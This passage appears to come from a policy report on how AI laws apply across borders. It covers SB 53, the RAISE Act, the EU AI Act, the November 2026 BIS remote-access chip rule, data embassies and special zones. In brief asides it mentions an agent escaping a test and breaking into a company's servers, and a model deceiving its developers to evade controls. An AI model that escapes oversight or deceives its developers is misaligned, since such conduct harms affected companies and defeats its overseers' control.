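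The constitutional objection is that one state may not regulate commerce in the others. It comes from the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), about a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that practical effects in other states make a state law almost automatically invalid. The doctrine mainly targets laws that favour a state's own businesses over outsiders.

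This helps the states, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act appears to favour local developers. But the pork law applied to sales inside California, while SB 53 applies to whoever trained the model, wherever they trained it. A developer that neither trained nor offered its model in California would have a much better case than the pork producers had. The RAISE Act is easier to defend on this point because it requires a link to New York. The same objection could be raised against SB 315, Illinois' measure on frontier AI, and its strength would likewise depend on the link to Illinois.

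### One model under all these laws

Suppose a company has its headquarters in San Francisco, offices in New York and Dublin, and annual revenue of $5 billion. In 2027 it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a Malaysian data centre. For six months only its employees use the model, mostly to write code and run experiments for its next model. The company then releases it everywhere except the EU.

During training, Malaysia has territorial jurisdiction over the data centre and could regulate the run. California's law also applies, because the company has started training a model above the threshold and earns more than $500 million. The RAISE Act probably applies if engineers in New York help develop the model, though a court might have to decide how much work counts as developing it "in part" there. The AI Act would also apply under the Commission's statement that duties begin with the large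 pre-training run. The company could reply that it isn't the provider of a covered model, because it doesn't plan to place this model on the EU market.

Once internal use begins, California can expect summaries of the company's risk assessments. New York has a stronger claim than before if employees there use the model. The EU's position depends on what happens in Dublin:

- If the Dublin engineers use the model through a coding assistant, Pistillo's argument applies in full: the company has put a system into service for its own use in the Union. The company would answer that this is a purely internal process. The Commission could reply that writing code for the next commercial model is essential to providing a product.
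- If the Dublin office cannot use the model but receives code that it wrote, the Commission would have to rely on the test for output used in the Union. That test is for systems, so it would still need Recital 97 to reach the model.
- If neither the model nor its output reaches Dublin, the AI Act probably does not apply. An agent that escaped from a test and broke into a German company's servers might change this. Regnier's statement implies that the Commission would claim authority over the developer, and the four members of Parliament would say that the law gives it none.

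California requires the company to publish information about the model when it releases it, including the model's intended uses and the results of risk assessments. The RAISE Act applies more clearly than before, because the model is now available in New York. The company has not placed the model on the EU market, so the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models should not apply.

The model may still reach Europe through a customer, such as a Brazilian firm that builds it into a product and sells that product in Spain. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if the original developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from distribution, the company that brings the model into the EU counts as its provider. The Brazilian firm would then be responsible for the risks of a model that it did not train and may know little about. If the San Francisco company's exclusion was unclear,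 for instance because its terms banned EU users but its sales staff helped them sign up, the Commission could argue that the San Francisco company was the provider.

### Overlap and gaps

Several authorities may claim jurisdiction over the same developer at once. While the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, Virkkunen noted that several American states were also investigating. These authorities may want different information. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury (Goodwin, 2025). The Hugging Face hack injured nobody, so it would not qualify in that category, but it might qualify in another that covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls. The Commission, by contrast, wants to hear about any incident of this kind that took place in Europe.

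Overlapping laws are expensive for companies, but they can help regulators, because one may learn what another missed. California removed one source of overlap when SB 53 pre-empted local regulation of frontier models within the state. No comparable rule settles conflicts between California and the EU.

Gaps are harder to notice because nobody has to report anything. A start-up with billions in investment but no product could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and use it internally for years. It would have to report critical safety incidents to California, but it would not have to send summaries of internal risk because its revenue would be below $500 million. If it kept the model out of the EU, the AI Act would probably not apply either. A Chinese company that trained and used a model only in China would fall outside all of these laws unless California enforced SB 53's definition literally,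 which it would have no practical way to do.

A regulator can also lack access to a model that it has good reason to examine. The US government had restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos model abroad. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, the EU's cybersecurity agency could test the model only after months of negotiations, and a European official said this could happen again.

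### Whether market access spreads strict rules

The EU's chance of influencing companies beyond its borders depends largely on the size of its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the mechanism in 2012 and called it the Brussels effect. A company that wants to sell in a large market has to follow that market's rules. If making two versions of the product costs more than applying the strict rules everywhere, the company will follow them everywhere.

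The argument fits the training of frontier models well. Few companies would pay for a second training run of 10^26 FLOP just for a European version. When they test a model's safety for EU regulators, they also learn about the model they sell in Brazil. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when the risks become unacceptable. A company could hardly limit its reassessment of a model to European customers.

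However, companies can easily offer a model in some countries and block it in others. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU that year and brought them to European iPhones in 2025. Meta's complaint was mainly about data protection, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, so neither case is direct evidence about the AI Act. But both were willing to go without part of a market of about 450 million people, at least for a time.

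The delay over Mythos is even weaker evidence, because the restriction came from Washington, not from a company avoiding European rules. When a model is kept out of the EU, for whatever reason, the Commission loses its clearest legal basis for regulating it, and threatening to close the market has no effect on a developer that has already left. People in the EU may still be exposed, because an agent running in another country can break into computers in Europe.

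## Export-control lines: destinations, headquarters and amounts of compute

The EU can set conditions for models that enter its market. The United States can also set conditions for the chips that train them, because American vendors supply nearly all of the world's AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, decides who needs a licence for these chips, and its rules still apply after the first sale. If an owner ships a chip from Germany to Poland, the shipment is a "reexport" under American law. If an owner in Malaysia starts using a chip for a different kind of customer, BIS may call that a "transfer (in-country)". Either can require a BIS licence.

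BIS has used three tests to draw its export-control lines: the country where a chip goes, where the company that gets or uses it is headquartered, and the amount of computing power. A January 2025 rule, which BIS never enforced, relied mainly on countries and amounts. The rule that replaced it in November 2026 relies mainly on headquarters and amounts.

Both rules measure computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the H100 at 15,832 TPP, which corresponds to 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so its TPP is the same at both bit lengths.

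### Three tiers and a line through the EU

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier, which could import chips almost freely, consisted of the United States and 18 other countries, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier, which received none of the exceptions, consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The middle tier contained all other countries, including India, Malaysia, Israel and Switzerland.

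According to TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*, buyers in each middle-tier country could together purchase the equivalent of at most 50,000 advanced chips. A government could double this limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Buyers that met certain security requirements could become "National Verified End Users" and purchase up to 320,000 over two years. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence.

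The 50,000-chip ceiling was a quarter of what xAI had installed in Colossus. A middle-tier country could therefore have built a sizable national supercomputer, but it would have needed special permission to build a campus of the largest kind.

Ten EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were in the top tier. The other seventeen, including Austria, Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier. EU law lets goods move freely between members, but a German company that moved its H100s to a data centre in Poland would have reexported them from one tier to another. Headquarters mattered as well. A company headquartered in a top-tier country could apply for a status that let it build data centres in the middle tier, while a Polish company could not. BIS required companies with this status to place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier.

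The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the aim as stopping countries of concern from training advanced AI on chips sold abroad, while allowing ordinary uses such as banking and telecommunications. A ceiling on a country's chip imports can serve this aim even when nobody knows who is using the chips. If Malaysia can import only 50,000 chips, Chinese developers can use at most 50,000 there. But the ceiling also limits Malaysian banks and universities that have no connection to China.

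Industry associations had objected before the Diffusion Rule came out. In SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), a letter to White House officials, they warned that limits on supply could alienate America's partners and slow growth in emerging economies. They also thought the Chinese government would gain influence wherever demand for computing power was growing. Partner governments protested too, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. The replacement took eighteen months, during which the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations without effect.

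### The market for rented chips

Since October 2023, BIS had used a headquarters test, under which sellers needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The test stopped a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary from buying H100s, but did not clearly stop it from renting them.

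Older guidance suggested that renting computing capacity was legal. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that a provider of computing capacity does not export anything to its customer, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the stricter guidance accompanying the May 2025 announcement covered certain AI training even when the chips belonged to a cloud provider. But BIS did not ban renting as such.

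Companies built data centres to suit the export controls. National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips while demand in China fell sharply. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but many others did not have to be shipped there, because a customer in Shenzhen could use them over the Internet.

A rule based on destinations would treat all of these chips as Malaysian or Thai. The Diffusion Rule would have limited their number, but would also have limited everyone else's. The November 2026 rule is instead meant to identify the customers, which leaves most users in Malaysia unrestricted but requires sellers to know facts they often cannot see.

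### The data-centre rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and added a control on data centres that serve companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 destination, or companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, such companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

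Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed destinations. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24, from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe, while National Law Review counts 22. The difference hardly matters here, because few companies in places like Haiti or South Sudan rent AI chips in bulk. The list does matter for China, which includes Hong Kong for this purpose. But BIS uses a list that serves arms policy, so if the US added a country because of a civil war, that country's companies would also lose access to large amounts of rented compute.

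"Aggregate TPP" is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. BIS adds up the TPP accessed at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", which share workloads and work as a single pool. The link can be digital, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing 2,000 chips among four buildings in different cities and running them together.

It is less clear whether BIS also adds together the compute of separate customers. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same site, they have 15.8 million TPP in total but only 1.58 million each. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten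 advises operators to track compute for each customer group.

BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator in Thailand that treats its customer list as confidential may therefore find no one willing to sell it chips.

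The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. BIS treats this change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the current operator had no part in the original import. Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not settle what happens to operators that have applied but received no decision by then.

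Compute that only runs commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, is exempt. This would help Chinese retailers and social media companies with customers abroad. But the software must not generate anything new, so a shop that added a chatbot on the same chips would lose the exemption. Katten also found that the operative text is inconsistent with BIS's introduction. The operative text exempts these systems if the supplier files a report, while the introduction gives existing operators 90 days and then requires a licence.

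BIS now maintains that an older test, from October 2023, always covered data centres where a company from a D:5 country was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. That test and the new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP cover different cases. A Chinese company that rents 300 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre is the main user but is well below the new threshold. If it rents 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a large one, it exceeds the threshold but uses only 1% of the site.

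### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

The threshold equals about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). The number is smaller for newer chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed it, as would five of the company's 72-chip racks.

To convert the threshold into a training run, one can divide it by 16, the bit length. This gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second at peak speed. Chips do not run at peak speed during training, so assume that they reach 40% of it, and that they run for a full year without interruption, which is about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

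7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under 10^25 FLOP, the EU's line for systemic risk. The total is a rough calculation, not a BIS figure, and its closeness to the EU's line may be a coincidence. It would be 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% of peak speed and 1.2 × 10^25 at 50%. A developer that could train entirely with 8-bit numbers would get twice as many operations from the same TPP and would cross the EU's line in a little over six months.

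Reaching California's 10^26 line with 700 H100s would take more than ten years at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold at one data centre could adapt existing models or run finished ones for many users, but it could not keep up with frontier training. It could rent another 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators without crossing the threshold at any site. If it then used all three sites for one training run, the sites would probably count as linked. It could run separate experiments at each site, or copies of a finished model for different customers, without linking them. The threshold therefore limits a single large training run more than it limits large-scale use.

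### Licences by destination

The rule still uses lists of countries. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500, exporting advanced chips to about 40 destinations required a licence, whoever the buyer was. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with prohibited users, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Exports to these five countries need no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the exporter must then file monthly reports identifying the parties, the product, the quantity and the TPP.

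BIS set separate terms for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Most shipments there need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, and recipients on a list of approved companies need none. Applications for the five new countries get no such presumption. BIS decides them case by case, considering how well the country controls exports and cooperates with American enforcement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS also presumes approval for most countries on two older lists of security concerns, groups D:1 and D:4. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, but on paper it faces a stricter review than some countries that the United States trusts less.

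The two kinds of licence are independent, so a shipment may need either, both or neither. The following cases assume all the chips are H100s.

| Data centre | Customers | Licence because of the destination | Licence because of the customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American operator in Malaysia, 100,000 chips | A Shenzhen developer rents all of them | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia, 500 chips | Malaysian companies | Yes | No |
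| French operator in Poland, 10,000 chips | A Chinese company rents 700 | No | No |
| French operator in Poland, 10,000 chips | A Chinese company rents 800 | No | Yes |
| American operator in Virginia, 10,000 chips | A Chinese company rents all of them | No | No |

In the first case, BIS's data-centre control counts the chips as Chinese because their user is Chinese. The user has access to about 1.6 billion TPP, more than 130 times the threshold, and the rule has no exception for American operators. If the same operator served only Malaysian and American customers, it could install any number of chips in Malaysia, although it might have reached a limit under the Diffusion Rule.

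In the last case, a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia that it could not rent in Poland. National Law Review explains that chips in an American data centre have never left the country, so there is no export for the rule to restrict. Other American laws may still apply to the customer.

### Doubts about headquarters

The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, and companies can move. A start-up founded in Hangzhou might register in Singapore and move its chief executive there while most of its engineers stay in China. If no Chinese company owns it, it could argue that both its headquarters and its ultimate parent are in Singapore and that it may rent as many chips as it likes. BIS says the ownership checks are meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

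However, the checks are broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The checks cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. If the founders of the Singaporean start-up still live in Hangzhou and hold most of its shares, the data centre should report this to its supplier, but it is unclear whether the supplier then needs a licence.

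Law firms read the rule differently on this point. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that persons in D:5 countries own or control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says only that BIS appears to interpret "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control as well as ownership. Most other firms keep to the headquarters wording.

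Minority stakes are harder still. If a Chinese fund owns 20% of a developer in London, the fund is hardly its ultimate parent, but the stake is direct ownership, which the customer checks should reveal. A cautious supplier might ask for a licence or refuse the sale. A less cautious one might conclude that the developer is still British. An investor can also have control without a large stake, for instance through a right to appoint directors.

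Another BIS rule, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, has an ownership test but is not in force. Under it, restrictions on certain companies that BIS has listed by name also applied to affiliates in which they owned at least 50%. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. So a joint venture in Singapore does not currently come under these restrictions merely because a listed Chinese company owns half of it.

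The Affiliates Rule would not define a headquarters even if BIS revived it. It applies to affiliates owned by specific listed companies, while the data-centre control applies to every company from a D:5 country, listed or not. A Chinese developer that BIS has never listed would come under the data-centre control only. The Singaporean start-up with founders in Hangzhou would escape the Affiliates Rule too, unless a listed company owned at least half of it.

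The customer may also be an intermediary with no Chinese owners. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation extends the rule to a customer that trains models for a company from a D:5 country, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. Otherwise, a Chinese developer could pay a Brazilian contractor to rent the chips and train the model.

The last part of that list could apply much more broadly. A French company might train a model on 5,000 H100s in Sweden and sell access to thousands of businesses, including a car maker in Guangzhou. On a literal reading, the French company is providing a model to a Chinese one. BIS could count all 5,000 chips, or only the few that process the car maker's requests, which would almost certainly fall below the threshold. Counting only those few fits the aim of limiting access to "significant" compute much better, but a supplier that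 has to decide before shipping may prefer not to rely on that interpretation.

### Where chip designers have their headquarters

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent American chips might design its own and have a factory abroad make them. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened chip factories' duties to check for this. The rule presumes that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless the factory or the company that packages the chip can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to show this.

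These manufacturers now need a BIS licence to ship an advanced data-centre chip to any destination if its designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". BIS approves companies individually. Designers can be authorised only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, two lists made up largely of American allies. Holland & Knight notes that this leaves out Israel, which has many chip designers. If an unapproved Israeli company has a factory in Taiwan make such a chip for a customer in France, the factory needs an American licence to ship it, although none of the three places is under an embargo.

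Moving an office helps a company less here than under the data-centre control. For the narrower ways of rebutting the presumption, BIS separately considers the designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters, according to a second National Law Review analysis (2026). A Chinese-owned design office in the Netherlands would fail because of where its parent is headquartered, while a Dutch-owned office in Malaysia would fail because of its own location, even though nobody in China has a stake in it.

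### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the existing ones. If a company in Shenzhen may not own 10,000 H100s because it might train military AI on them, it makes little difference to American security whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Malaysia. BIS says such models might, for example, support better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. However, it treats renting chips less strictly than owning them. It reviews licence applications for remote access case by case, but presumes that it will deny most direct sales to Chinese companies.

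WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items, but renting out a chip changes neither its location nor its owner. BIS answers by treating a change in how the chip is used as a transfer. A court might reasonably question whether BIS already had this power, because the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers to remote access. Congress has not passed the bill.

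The objection is stronger against BIS's claim that the 2023 control always covered data centres whose main user is a Chinese company. If that is right, some operators have been breaking the law for three years, and BIS advises them to disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. The 2023 wording, "for an entity", can be read as BIS reads it, but BIS had published guidance that providing computing capacity was not an export, and operators had good reason to rely on it. The new threshold does not have this problem for chips shipped after the rule took effect.

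Companies have also begun to question the threshold. WilmerHale calls it notably low, since the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much in small orders without a licence. The comparison is imperfect, because the old allowance limited what each customer could import in a year, while the new threshold limits what covered companies can use at a data centre. For example, a Polish bank with no Chinese customers could buy 3,000 H100s without a licence under the new rule, but would have exceeded the small-order allowance under the old one.

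The exemption for American recipients is probably the greatest grievance for the five added countries. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to buy 500 H100s for local hospitals, while an American competitor in Malaysia can buy 50,000 without one, and the supplier only has to report them. BIS can reply that American companies are easier to investigate and punish if chips disappear. But the exemption also gives American operators an advantage in countries that want their own operators, and it encourages the dependence on foreign providers that many governments are trying to reduce.

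A Malaysian operator cannot easily ignore the rule, because it will want newer chips in a few years and BIS can tell suppliers not to sell to it. BIS also warns that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or worse treatment under export controls. These threats work as long as American chips have no good substitute. If Chinese chips became competitive, an operator with mostly Chinese customers could buy those instead, and the American rule would no longer cover its data centre.

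## Special zones and places of disputed status

Most AI rules are written as if every data centre were in one state whose officials could enter it, but this is not true everywhere. A governance zone is an area, inside a state or spanning several, with its own AI or data rules, and in some zones the host government promises to keep its own officials out. Taiwan presents a different problem, because its officials can enter any building on the island but work for a government that most states do not recognise.

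### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps essential government data in a server room in Luxembourg, usually called a data embassy, so that its public services can continue if its main servers at home fail. The two governments signed an agreement about the data embassy on 20 June 2017. Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the Luxembourg bill to approve the agreement, reproduces the text.

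Article 3 makes the premises "inviolable". No official of Luxembourg may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative, although the agreement presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, and its data count as state archives, so a court in Luxembourg cannot seize either. Luxembourg must give the room the same level of protection as its own facilities.

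However, the room is still part of Luxembourg. Siim Sikkut, Estonia's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction", which goes further than the agreement does. International and EU law govern the agreement, and Luxembourg's law supplements them where applicable. Luxembourg's government explained to parliament that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the agreement gives people no immunity. If an Estonian engineer committed a crime in the server room, the police could arrest him as soon as he came out.

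Estonia wanted a separate treaty because the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects ordinary embassies, was written before anyone thought of protecting servers. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia did not want to be the first to test in court whether the convention applied to them. Monaco opened its own "e-embassy" in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

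Suppose Estonia had a much larger hall on the same terms and trained a frontier model there. Luxembourg could not send in inspectors without Estonia's approval. Cutting the power would probably break the agreement too, because Luxembourg has to provide the premises in full working condition. Luxembourg could argue that training a model is incompatible with the agreed purpose, which is to host Estonian data and information systems. Estonia would reply that a model is an information system. If they could not settle the dispute, it would go to three arbitrators. Luxembourg could also terminate the agreement, but termination takes effect only after 24 months, and the training run would probably be over by then.

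The ban on entry mentions only Luxembourg's officials, but the premises' exemption from search is general, so the EU's AI Office would presumably need Estonia's cooperation as well. Estonia is at least an EU member, unlike Monaco.

An international agreement on AI could deal with this in advance by forbidding its parties from granting inviolability to any site with more than a stated amount of compute, or by requiring the guest state to accept inspections before it moves in.

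### Saudi Arabia's draft hub law

Saudi Arabia has proposed something similar for commercial computing. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the draft had not been enacted as of May 2026 and that, despite its title, it does not regulate AI.

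A hub would be a data centre or a clearly defined part of one. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* and Bird & Bird's *KSA* describe three types:

- A private hub would host only the data of a foreign state that has a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. It would operate under that state's law and have extensive privileges and immunities.
- An extended hub would build on a private hub by letting private operators host services there, if the governments made an additional arrangement.
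- A virtual hub would host customers' data and applications under the law of the foreign state where the customer is domiciled.

The private hub goes further than Estonia's server room, because Luxembourg promised not to enter the room but did not replace its own law with Estonia's. In a private hub, the guest state's inspectors could examine a training run under their own law, while Saudi inspectors would have only the access the bilateral agreement gave them. Access to an extended hub would also depend on the additional arrangement.

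Inspection would be hardest in a virtual hub. If a Brazilian company trained a model there, a Brazilian court could order the disclosure or preservation of the company's content, and the Saudi authorities would help enforce a final order. Brazil might get the training records this way, but an order for data does not obviously entitle a Brazilian official to enter the building and count the chips. According to Bird & Bird, the Saudi authorities could also intervene if foreign involvement threatened the kingdom's vital interests. Saudi Arabia could therefore obstruct a foreign investigation without having to conduct its own.

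One building might have customers from ten countries. An inspector who wanted to know whether its chips had all worked on a single training run might then need court orders from all ten. A developer could also set up its subsidiary in whichever country had the weakest AI law and operate under that law in Saudi Arabia.

The hub law would not displace American export controls, because the supplier's duties do not depend on whose law covers the data. If a developer in Shenzhen rented 1,000 H100s in a virtual hub, Chinese courts could issue orders about its data, but the chips would be in Saudi Arabia and the supplier would need a licence from BIS. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* notes that the draft lets the Saudi cabinet choose the authority that would supervise the hubs. That authority would have to deal with all these claims.

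### The dispute over New Clark City

New Clark City is a government development on former American military land, about 100 km north of Manila. In April 2026 the Philippines joined the US-led coalition Pax Silica, and the Philippine and US governments announced a 1,620-hectare economic security zone there. It would be the coalition's first industrial hub.

The offer came from the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), the Philippine agency that redevelops former bases. According to Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica seen breaking ground in LEC by 2028* (2026), BCDA proposed to provide the land rent-free for two years, formally for a "Pax Silica Coordination Office" that would coordinate mineral supplies, industrial planning and private investment. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine-US economic security zone eyes groundbreaking before Marcos steps down* (2026) adds that BCDA would still own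 the land, while the United States would be the master lessee and develop the infrastructure. GMA News' *PH, US plan 4,000-acre industrial hub in Luzon Economic Corridor* (2026) reports that the American fact sheet left the long-term framework to be settled later.

That framework soon became controversial. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that the hub would operate under US common law and have protections like those of an American embassy. The lease could be renewed for 99 years, according to the summary in The Indian Express's *Why the Pax Silica-backed Luzon AI hub sparked a sovereignty debate*.

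On 18 May, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, visited the site. He indicated that embassy-like status for it was among the investor protections up for negotiation, according to Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026). Joshua Bingcang, the head of BCDA, said the same day that the United States had already asked for this status and that the Philippines had refused because it would violate Philippine law. When reporters asked Helberg whether Washington would keep pressing for it, he said he was "not going to get ahead of those conversations", according to The Star's *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub* (2026).

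Two days later Helberg wrote on X that the hub would combine "the predictability and certainty of American law" with Asian speed and scale. But on 22 May, according to Manila Bulletin's *PCCI backs rejection of US immunity* (2026), Bingcang said Helberg had made clear that the United States would not seek immunity from criminal or civil law. Helberg later said the reports had taken his remarks out of context, according to an August analysis by Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute. The Philippine account is thus that Washington asked for immunity, was refused and dropped the request, whereas the American account is that Washington wanted legal certainty for investors and was misunderstood as demanding immunity.

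Part of the difference may come from treating two proposals as one. Investors can agree to settle their contract disputes under American law, as companies often do, and still be subject to the Philippine police. An embassy-like status would be a much larger concession. Helberg did not clearly separate the two in his public remarks. Philippine officials were not entirely consistent either. The Star reports that the zone would come under the Special Economic Zone Act and BCDA's own law, while Manila Bulletin names the Investors' Lease Act and BCDA's law.

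The governments still had no agreement when President Trump visited Manila in November, although trade officials were aiming for a framework by the end of the year (Smith, 2026, *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*). On 1 December Helberg said the aim was to treat Philippine law as "sacrosanct" while giving investors predictability. When asked about special rules for the zone, he cited no specific law (Daily Tribune, 2026, *Philippines holds final say on Clark AI hub as talks continue*).

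Probably no one will train a frontier model there. President Marcos said on 20 November that the site would have no data centres, as SunStar's *Marcos* (2026) reports. If a later government allowed them, Philippine officials could inspect a training run under the arrangement Manila describes, because a lease leaves the land under Philippine jurisdiction. The United States might be able to enter the building as master lessee, but only under a tenant's contractual right.

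Under the embassy-like arrangement, Philippine officials would need American permission to enter. The Philippines could sign an AI treaty that provided for inspections but be unable to carry it out on 1,620 hectares of its own territory. More zones may raise the same issue. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes a working group on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", as Tulsa Today reports. The declaration does not define either term.

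### Taiwan in American rules and in Pax Silica

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its status is disputed. It has its own government, courts and army. China claims it as a province, and only about a dozen states recognise it. Since the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971, Taiwan has been unable to join most treaties, which are usually open only to states.

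If China and the United States agreed to let inspectors into the chip factories on their territory, Beijing would say that this covered Taiwan, but it has no officials there who could give inspectors access. Taipei would almost certainly turn away inspectors who came on Beijing's authority. If they came at Taipei's invitation instead, Beijing might object that the agreement was treating Taiwan as a state. Excluding Taiwan would avoid the dispute but leave the most important factories uninspected. This would be a serious problem for the draft superintelligence agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, which relies on monitoring chip production.

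Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, American laws that refer to foreign countries also apply to Taiwan, even though the United States does not recognise it as a state. BIS can therefore treat Taiwan as an export destination and as the home of companies. For example, BIS includes Taiwan on its list of eligible home jurisdictions for chip designers.

This favourable treatment does not amount to membership. BIS writes the rules and can change them without Taiwan's consent. The rules apply to companies that make or handle certain chips, not to the government in Taipei, which made no commitments by being on the list.

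Taiwan's role in Pax Silica is looser still. It took part in the first summit in December 2025 without signing the declaration, and it remains an observer. It also did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, which has ten signatories. That declaration calls its signatories "participants", a word that could easily have included Taiwan. Taiwan's disputed status is probably one reason it did not sign, but observer status alone does not prove this, since Canada is also an observer.

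An observer can also lose its place more easily than a member. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, as an observer from 2009 to 2016. It needed an invitation each year and did not receive one in 2017.

### Ways to bind Taiwan without recognising it

Several older agreements include Taiwan under names that leave open whether it is a state. Its duties under these agreements range from almost none to accepting regular inspections.

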